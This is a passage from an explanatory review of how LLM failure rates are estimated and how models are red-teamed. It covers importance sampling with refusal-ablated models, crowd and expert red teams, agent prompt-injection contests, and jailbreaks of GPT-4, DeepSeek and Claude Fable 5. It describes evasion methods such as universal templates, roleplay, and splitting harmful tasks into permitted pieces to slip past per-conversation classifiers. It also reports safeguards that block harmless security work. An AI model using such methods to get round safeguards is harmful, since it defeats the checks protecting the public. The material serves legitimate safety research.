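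The model can also become more predictable by failing more often. When the researchers removed the safeguard against this and kept the same split throughout training, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler form of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training also needs examples of the rare queries, so it can't be expected to help with a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

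### Measuring rare answers to one query

The line is only as accurate as the elicitation probabilities that go into it. Anthropic mostly used fixed sentences because measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by drawing answers takes a very large number of samples, and 500 samples would miss such an answer 95% of the time. Two other papers at ICML 2026 address this problem for a single fixed input.

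Angell and colleagues use importance sampling: they draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for having done so. To make the unsafe version, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which the two differ, and partly remove it, which weakens the tendency to refuse. They then count each harmful answer x in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

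estimate = average of [p_original(x) / p_unsafe(x)] × h(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 if not. With invented numbers, suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully in 250 of 500 samples, and that the original was on average 5,000 times less likely to give those answers. The estimate is then 250/5,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000.

If the unsafe version mostly gives answers that the original would almost never give, a few samples with large weights dominate the average and the estimate becomes erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the best strength of the change, and also blend the two models or let the unsafe one write only the opening words. On requests for harmful help, their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. On leading questions that might draw flattery or made-up facts, importance sampling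 was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and helped most where bad answers were rarest.

They also used estimates from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict how likely the worst of the other 70% was to exceed various levels of risk, and the predictions were close. This was an easier test than Anthropic's. The 70% that stood in for deployment was little more than twice the size of the 30% used for evaluation, and because the split was random, both sets probably included rewordings of nearly every original request.

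Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a different technique, borrowed from the physics of molecules. They estimated how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Starting from one continuation of a fixed opening, the procedure cuts the text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours harder text. By gradually strengthening this preference, they reached continuations that ordinary sampling almost never produces. They then combined the samples from all the strengths and corrected for the preference to recover the original probabilities.

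The researchers could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than 4.2 million ordinary samples could, while generating roughly the same number of words. The hardest texts were strings of a repeated syllable. Nothing like them appeared in the training stories, yet the model gave them a fairly high probability once the repetition had begun. A developer could use this to build a lightweight filter that watches for repetition. In the far tail, some estimates changed by about their own size when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, so those are good only to an order of magnitude.

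The technique of Angell and colleagues requires access to the model's weights, while that of Dorman and colleagues requires only the model's answers, so an outside researcher could in principle apply it to a commercial model. But Dorman's procedure needs a measure that rises gradually towards the rare event, as readability scores do. A judge that outputs only "harmful" or "not harmful" gives the search no direction until it has succeeded. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since the study generated about a billion tokens (word fragments) for a single opening. Google handles that many in a few seconds across all its Gemini traffic, but a test with thousands of different queries would need thousands of times as many.

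Both techniques work by producing the failures the developer is worried about. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this can itself be dangerous if the failures are severe, which is one reason to prefer extrapolating from near misses. For example, an agent with access to real systems could do damage that is harder to undo than a harmful paragraph in a sealed test.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating how often very small models choose a particular next word across many inputs, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned zero. Their own method works on the model's internal activity and breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-billion event can consist of nine successive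 one-in-ten steps. It did best or nearly best when errors in both directions counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an older method that tends to guess too high could beat it. This bias would therefore suit estimates of the gravest failures, but for minor ones it would send staff looking for problems that hardly ever occur.

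## What human red teams have done and found

A statistical forecast starts from a set of test queries, and in the early years of red-teaming people wrote most of those queries by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of a human red-teaming exercise. Anthropic paid 324 people to attack its models, then released a dataset of their 38,961 attacks. The study predates ChatGPT and the models are long obsolete, so the success rates are now only of historical interest. The study is still useful because it documents who the testers were, how they worked and how often they agreed, details that companies seldom publish about their own testing.

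### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

All the testers lived in the United States. Anthropic recruited 307 of them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 on the freelancing site Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, which took half an hour or less. Anthropic asked the testers to make the AI "behave badly" and gave them a short list of example topics, but otherwise let them decide what to try.

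At each turn the tester saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. This gave the tester two chances to catch a failure. Anthropic also used these choices to train a separate preference model, which scores how harmless an answer is.

The targets came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, or weights) and four types:

- a plain language model, shown one sample conversation so that it would act as a chatbot
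- the same model shown fourteen sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a "rejection sampling" model, which drew sixteen answers from the second type and kept the two that the preference model scored as least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusted the second type to produce answers that the preference model scored highly

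Anthropic assigned testers to models at random without telling them which one they had. Nearly half the attacks targeted the largest model of the second type, because those attacks were used to train the preference model.

Anthropic measured success in two ways. Testers rated their own attacks from 0 to 4, and by that measure about 35% succeeded. The preference model also scored every answer, and Anthropic used the worst score in each conversation as the second measure.

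Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations to check the human ratings. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The original tester and the three reviewers reached 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The reviewers alone reached 0.55. This is poor agreement for a measurement. If people can't agree on which conversations were failures, nobody can work out what share of failures a judge catches, and correcting for an imperfect judge requires that number.

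In the best-known result, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend. Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at any size, although they often stayed harmless by being evasive. The fourteen sample conversations made little difference. This surprised the researchers because the technique had worked well in their earlier tests, which used fixed prompts that were probably less hostile than a person trying to cause trouble.

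The RLHF trend is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it appears in the preference model's scores, while the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had also trained the RLHF models to maximise a preference model's score, so the training would partly explain high scores from that kind of model.

About 50 testers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were much better at it than others. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, which rewarded speed. Some workers settled on a template that asked for an insult beginning with some letter for some group, then changed the letter and the group. Ganguli and colleagues checked that differences in skill between testers didn't explain their main results. But attacks from one template still amount to far fewer independent tests than the same number of distinct attacks.

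The gaps in the dataset are probably its most useful lesson. The most common topics in a sample labelled by reviewers were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent misconduct such as lying and cheating. Attempts to elicit non-violent misconduct succeeded relatively often, perhaps because it is subtler. The researchers saw no attempts to get malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and succeeded by asking them to play a malevolent character, a type of attack absent from the dataset's nearly 39,000 attempts.

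### Expert teams

Companies were already turning to smaller groups of specialists. *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, describes some early examples. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to test GPT-4, starting in August 2022. Microsoft had more than 20 of its own specialists test the raw GPT-4 model, then more than 50 test Bing Chat, its first product built on GPT-4. The Bing Chat group worked in weekly sprints from a list of risks that Microsoft's first group had drawn up, and found new risks as well.

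In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours, about a month's work for one person, with biosecurity experts over six months. It taught them to jailbreak the model and gave them access without the monitoring used on the public product. This presumably let them spend their time on biology instead of getting past refusals.

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI divides red-teaming between staff and outsiders. Staff see a new model first, set the initial priorities, and handle tests that involve confidential material. Outsiders bring knowledge the company lacks, and their independence makes the results more credible. But they may have interests of their own. Those who also do research or run a business get an early look at an unreleased model, which OpenAI acknowledges is unfair to competitors. A tester may also discover a new jailbreak, so the company has to control who learns of it.

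Open-ended testing can turn up abilities nobody had planned to measure. GPT-4's testers noticed that the model could encrypt and decrypt text using encodings such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters and digits. OpenAI then built tests for whether one copy of the model could hide a message that another could read. Testers of GPT-4o's speech had varied voices and accents, and OpenAI used their recordings to help check whether the model worked equally well for different speakers.

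*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest published account of this kind of work. It draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team between 2021 and October 2024. The team starts from a plausible harm and works backwards to how somebody might cause it. That person may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into the failure by accident, and the team considers the accidental case probably worse.

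Simple methods often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, or better. One model usually refused requests for illegal material typed as text, but often complied when the instructions appeared in a picture. The team also found weaknesses outside the model, such as an outdated software component in a video-processing product that could let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal systems. A test that only sent prompts to the model and graded its answers would not have found that component.

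Microsoft's testers also use a good deal of automation. As the number of products grew, fully manual testing became impractical, so the team wrote PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates variations of a prompt, runs known attacks and grades the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues list several tasks they still want people to do.

One is specialist judgement. The team found that a language model could reliably spot hate speech or explicit sexual content but was less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. Another is knowledge of other cultures. When the team tested Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the models' safety training. But all three languages have plenty of text online, and a translated test still uses an English speaker's idea of what is harmful.

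The third is emotional understanding. Testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm, and judged how the replies might affect a real person. Microsoft was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for these judgements.

Judge models have since improved a great deal, so the point about specialist knowledge is probably weaker now. The point about guidelines has held up better because any judge still needs a policy to apply.

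### Crowds and prizes

A few dozen experts can't represent a billion users, so several organisations have tried opening testing to anyone. The first big attempt was in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. In a post for the White House, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. Visitors chose from a board of challenges on misinformation, privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

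The organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Participants exchanged about 74 messages each, and the total is tiny compared with ChatGPT's daily traffic.

The case for such an event therefore depends on who takes part. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, told ITPro Today that the public brings more diverse perspectives than a typical professional red team. CyberScoop reported that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safeguards, and that a red-teaming industry would be hard to build.

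The following year's event worked more like a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report failures. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), the organisers opened by declaring that the hackers would fail to find flaws in an open model called OLMo. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme then paid participants who showed that the model's public documentation needed to change. Participants needed more than a single bad answer, which proves little about a model that everyone expects to fail sometimes.

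Later contests were much larger and targeted agents rather than chatbots. Agents are models that can take actions such as sending emails or making purchases. Microsoft's *LLMail-Inject* (2025) let the public try prompt injections and adapt them as they went. The largest contest with published results ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeding more than 62,000 times.

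The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, a set of simulated tools and a forbidden goal. In one, participants had to trick an agent acting as a medical clerk into revealing another patient's records. Automated judges ruled first on whether an attack had succeeded, and participants could appeal to human experts at the UK's AI Security Institute. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. Only about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded, so the success rate again depends on whether sessions or attempts are counted.

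The 62,000 successful attacks, spread across 22 models and 44 scenarios, average about 64 for each pairing of model and scenario. One success is enough to prove that a model can fail in a scenario, but the others showed the organisers which methods carry over from one model to another. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and some needed almost no changes between scenarios. One template, with a slot for the forbidden request, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

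Some of the 62,000 successes must be variations on the same few ideas. The organisers also fixed the 44 goals in advance, so extra participants could find new ways to elicit a listed harm but couldn't add harms to the list. A contest like this gives good evidence about whether a determined person can get past a model's safeguards, but much weaker evidence about what else might go wrong.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a later Gray Swan contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, although a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results.

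Gray Swan's newest contest opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that when the platform began in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. A company that picked testers by qualifications would probably have overlooked the top performer, a lawyer from Melbourne.

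Models have since become much more robust, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The contest's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people interested. The relaunched platform therefore includes beginners' challenges and training certificates.

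### What limits testing by people

The 2022 crowdworkers cost Anthropic at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold, to $15 or more per attack. Contests look far cheaper, with the 2025 prizes coming to less than 10 cents per attempt and under $3 per successful attempt, though these figures exclude the organisers' costs.

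That price depends on people working mostly for fun, since the prize fund averaged about $86 a participant. Being confident of fewer than one failure a day at ChatGPT's scale would take 7.5 billion tests without a failure, which would cost $750 million even at 10 cents each. A developer also can't order a crowd to spend a month on a narrow topic such as medical questions in Burmese.

Reading and provoking disturbing material is also hard on people. Anthropic warned its testers about the content, urged them to take breaks and told them to choose only topics they could tolerate. The reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. They reported little distress, averaging 0.31 for "upset" on a scale from 0 to 4. However, only 15 people answered the survey, and they were paid hourly and had a group chat with the research staff.

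These protections can limit what gets tested. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the less common topics in the 2022 data, perhaps partly because testers could avoid what upset them. It would be hard to defend making them cover those topics. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise want testers to be able to step away from an operation and to have mental health support.

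Testers also tend to resemble one another. Of the 115 crowdworkers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. In July 2026 Microsoft wrote that many of the highest-risk failures require expertise, languages or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate. It announced an alliance of outside testers, which includes 18 universities on six continents according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The alliance should broaden the range of languages and regions, but university researchers are not typical users either.

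Red teams have to repeat all of this work when the model changes. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks, so retesting only the old failure isn't enough. Their roughly 80 operations over nearly four years average fewer than two a month for the whole company.

Recorded attacks can fill part of the gap. The organisers of the 2025 contest saved 4,700 successful ones and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. A single query per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten queries most models failed in nearly all of them. But a developer could train a model to resist only those attacks, so the organisers planned to keep the benchmark private and refresh it with attacks from new contests.

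## Safety assessments followed by public exploits

Many new attacks appear only after a model's release, when far more people try attacks and some publish the ones that work. In several well-known cases, new attacks appeared within days of a developer describing how carefully it had tested its model.

### Tay and GPT-4

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people's messages, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research later wrote that the company had stress-tested Tay and run user studies with diverse groups. Microsoft also had a successful chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users. A group of Twitter users got Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, partly through a feature that made it repeat whatever they typed, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. Lee apologised two days after the launch and wrote that the company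 had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Experience with XiaoIce was little help in predicting the attack, because its users were in a different country, used a different product and weren't trying to do the same thing.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, after the outside testing described in the previous section and six months of work on safety. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content. Two days later a student, Alex Albert, posted a jailbreak for it. Wired reported that Alex Polyakov, who runs a security company, needed only a couple of hours to get GPT-4 to write phishing emails and hateful statements. OpenAI had warned at launch that jailbreaks still existed. Its 82% figure measured how the model handled a set of requests, so it was compatible with Albert and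 Polyakov finding individual prompts that worked. OpenAI opened a bug bounty the following month but excluded jailbreaks from it.

### A jailbreak older than the model

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on its R1 model, and Fortune (2025) reported that the model failed every test. By May 2026 DeepSeek's newer models were much better at refusing direct requests. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

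The three researchers, who work at the nonprofit FAR.AI, then tried three simple attacks through DeepSeek's official API. One was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took them about 15 minutes. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks did not make its answers useless.

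In this case the exploit was public before DeepSeek released the model. DeepSeek could have found the failure in minutes by replaying an old attack. It may not have tried, it may have found the failure and released the model anyway, or it may have attempted a fix that failed. FAR.AI's test can't show which of these happened, but in each case a known failure reached the public. A test that used only direct requests would have given the model a perfect score.

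DeepSeek can still add a safeguard classifier to its own service, but anyone running an already downloaded copy of the weights can leave the classifier out.

### What a published exploit can prove

A published exploit proves that a failure exists. Finding it took at most the time between the model's release and the exploit's publication, and may have taken less, because people who discover a jailbreak can keep it to themselves.

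An exploit provides very little evidence of how often attacks succeed or how widely they are used. Albert's post doesn't show how many prompts he tried first, or how many people later used the one that worked. FAR.AI measured success rates, but only for three attacks on requests that its researchers chose.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they are well known for having gone wrong, and failed attempts to break a model are rarely reported. To estimate how often a safety assessment misses a serious exploit, a researcher would need a list of all releases, including those without a known exploit, and some measure of how hard people attacked each model. Famous models attract more attackers, which partly explains why some are exploited quickly.

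A screenshot of a forbidden answer doesn't show how much that answer would help someone do harm. The argument over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was mostly about this.

### How Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few vetted organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 trials on known flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous public model.

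Both versions have the same weights, so the public version depends on the safeguards around them. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a safeguard classifier, which helps decide whether to block the request. When a request is blocked, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead on most of Anthropic's products. An attacker therefore has to avoid the block to get more help than the older model gives.

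Anthropic wrote hacking tasks to test these layers, including exploiting vulnerabilities and building ransomware. It kept them easy enough for its older models to complete most of the time, so that any failure would be due to the safeguards, not the model's lack of skill. It then had staff, outside companies and paid volunteers attempt them. Some attacked Fable 5, while others attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards as a stand-in.

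| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Stand-in | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some multi-step attacks |
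| Trajectory Labs | Mostly the stand-in | About ten days | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly the stand-in | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| ALICE | Mostly the stand-in | One exercise | Completed no task |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single questions |

The programme was large by the standards of the field, but its 100,000 attempts are weaker evidence than they appear. They took an average of 36 seconds each, so many must have been quick tries. They also targeted the stand-in, whose probe Anthropic had trained on a different model. Participants couldn't automate their attacks because they had no programming interface, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists all of these as limits on its confidence. Its own automated attacker could rewind, as a real attacker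 might, and completed a small share of tasks, though some of those were simple and arguably harmless.

The private bounty adds little evidence. The public bounty produced two successes in 100,000 attempts against the stand-in. If Fable 5 had been as easy to break, the private bounty's 2,000 submissions would still have had about a 96% chance of producing no success.

The smaller tests are more informative. The unnamed partner and the UK's AI Security Institute both tested the final launch version with single hacking questions. The partner tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public, and none worked. The institute's experts developed a new one that worked within a few hours, and spent about two more days extending it to longer tasks. On those tasks, it sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably to the end. The institute cautioned that these were interim results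 from a short test, and that the time taken shouldn't be compared with times from its tests of other models.

Anthropic published the institute's findings on release day, while testing was still going on. It expected the classifiers to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but had never expected them to be unbreakable. If somebody found a universal jailbreak after that, the company planned to detect and fix it quickly. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

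### Release, suspension and return

Fable 5 became available on 9 June. Soon afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he used several AI agents together and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company said he had talked the model out of its own refusals, which it considered possible with nearly any language model, but hadn't got past the separate classifiers. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material.

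Others tested more systematically. 0DIN, a company that catalogues jailbreaks, found that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 before access to it ended, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on both models with 7,826 harmful goals. Both models resisted most attacks. Simple disguises for a request hardly ever worked, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's answers. These results don't contradict the launch tests, because they cover more kinds of harm than Anthropic's hacking tasks, but they show that many smaller failures remained.

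Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received an order under export control law at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the model's release. The order required the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

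Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison used a script to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and logged the first failure at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

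The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier succeeds against that specific technique over 99% of the time. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

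The time to the first exploit depends on what counts as an exploit. The UK institute got past the safeguards on single questions before release. Pliny's disputed claim came soon after release, and Amazon's finding led to a worldwide suspension within three days.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic argued from the start that Amazon's finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws were simple and already known, and other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It wrote that if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new.

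Anthropic later backed this up with tests. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one demonstrated exploit, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

The government's side is harder to reconstruct because its letter gave no details of the national security concern, but there is a reasonable case for worrying. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 and differs only in its safeguards. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks made this point to SC Media at the time of the release, calling such safeguards "speed bumps rather than barricades" (*‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*). Anthropic also wants its classifiers to block exploit writing, and in one case they didn't. An official who saw this three days after launch could not know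 what else the same method would produce.

The disagreement is about whether the technique would have worked on harder targets. Anthropic's comparison is convincing for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. But a weak model's ability to find the same simple flaws doesn't show what Fable 5 would have done with difficult software, where its advantage over other models is greatest. However, nobody has published evidence that the technique worked on such software, and the launch tests suggest that harder tasks were also harder to unblock.

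With no agreed scale, neither side could appeal to anything but its own judgement. In July Anthropic published a draft scale on which it had been working with partners, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It grades a jailbreak for hacking on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on
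- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

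The table gives a rough application to Amazon's finding, with the old DeepSeek jailbreak for comparison.

| Criterion | Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 | Public jailbreak of DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, if only the reported results count | Depends on what other tools offer |
| Breadth | Several flaws and one exploit; further reach unknown | All the areas FAR.AI tested |
| Ease of weaponization | Probably high, as the request was simple | High, as it worked unchanged |
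| Discoverability | Easy to think of, but reported privately | Highest, as it was on social media |

On Anthropic's reading, the finding that took Fable 5 offline worldwide belongs at the bottom of the scale. That rating depends entirely on the first criterion, capability gain. Someone who counts what the technique might have unlocked, and not only what Amazon's researchers got from it, would score the gain above zero. The other three criteria would then matter, and at least one of them looks high. The scale makes the disagreement easier to state, but settling it would require tests on harder software.

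Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of added risk, but it means that a jailbreak can become less severe without anybody fixing it. One developer's poor safeguards can also lower the severity scores of jailbreaks of its competitors' models. For example, jailbreaking Fable 5 gives an attacker no added capability if they can get the same help from an open model with a prompt from social media.

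Anthropic has an interest in a scale on which its own incident scores zero, and its partners also sell AI models, which is a reason to have somebody else do the scoring. The criteria seem sensible, though, because a jailbreak that gives neither beginners nor experts anything new should cause less alarm than one that gets a model to write novel exploits on request.

### False alarms and later versions

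Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier made Fable 5 flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company had already set the model's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a larger "safety margin" than for any earlier model. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complained at launch that the model rejected anything remotely connected to security, even a request to read a blog post. Another researcher found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

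Besides catching more attacks, a wide margin can limit the damage from those that succeed. Many jailbreaks only get an attacker slightly past the boundary, which does little damage if the nearest blocked requests are harmless. Anthropic says the known jailbreaks of Fable 5 are of this kind. The margin inconveniences programmers and defenders, who far outnumber attackers and so encounter the blocks far more often.

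Anthropic has been narrowing the margin since. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's blocks on biology by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, the new model blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 and lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software normally reaches users, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code.

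In June, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do mostly one thing, which was to find flaws in source code. Those answers counted as safeguard failures then, but Anthropic has since changed its policy to permit them. Attack success rates from before and after the change therefore can't be compared unless someone regrades the old answers.

Independent testing in the meantime supported Anthropic's general claim that its safeguards are hard to break. In July FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which avoids some of the weaknesses of case reports by running the same attacks on four models. Its researchers built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques, sent several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in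 an area. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding a jailbreak that worked in every area cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with this toolkit would cost over $14,000. FAR.AI warns that a skilled person could do better.

Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Fable 5. This is a weaker claim than its June statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, because a critical jailbreak must be universal and also easy to find, easy to use and effective on a highly capable model. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to develop might not qualify. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, continues the same arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes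 strong safeguards on hacking and biology for Fable 5.2, the public version, and expanded programmes through which organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Outside testers again found few problems with Fable 5.1. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts without getting anything an attacker could use. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to two of 200 questions, both on subjects with legitimate as well as harmful uses.

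Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, sending over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split a task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility, and never showed Fable 5.1 the overall goal. In four of those ten sessions, the testers got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the crucial steps.

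Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well unaided, which would again make the capability gain close to zero. But a classifier that judges one conversation at a time can't reliably catch this method, because the developer may want to allow every request in it. A test that grades each answer separately would miss it for the same reason and record all of those answers as passes.

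## Experiments in generating attacks with language models

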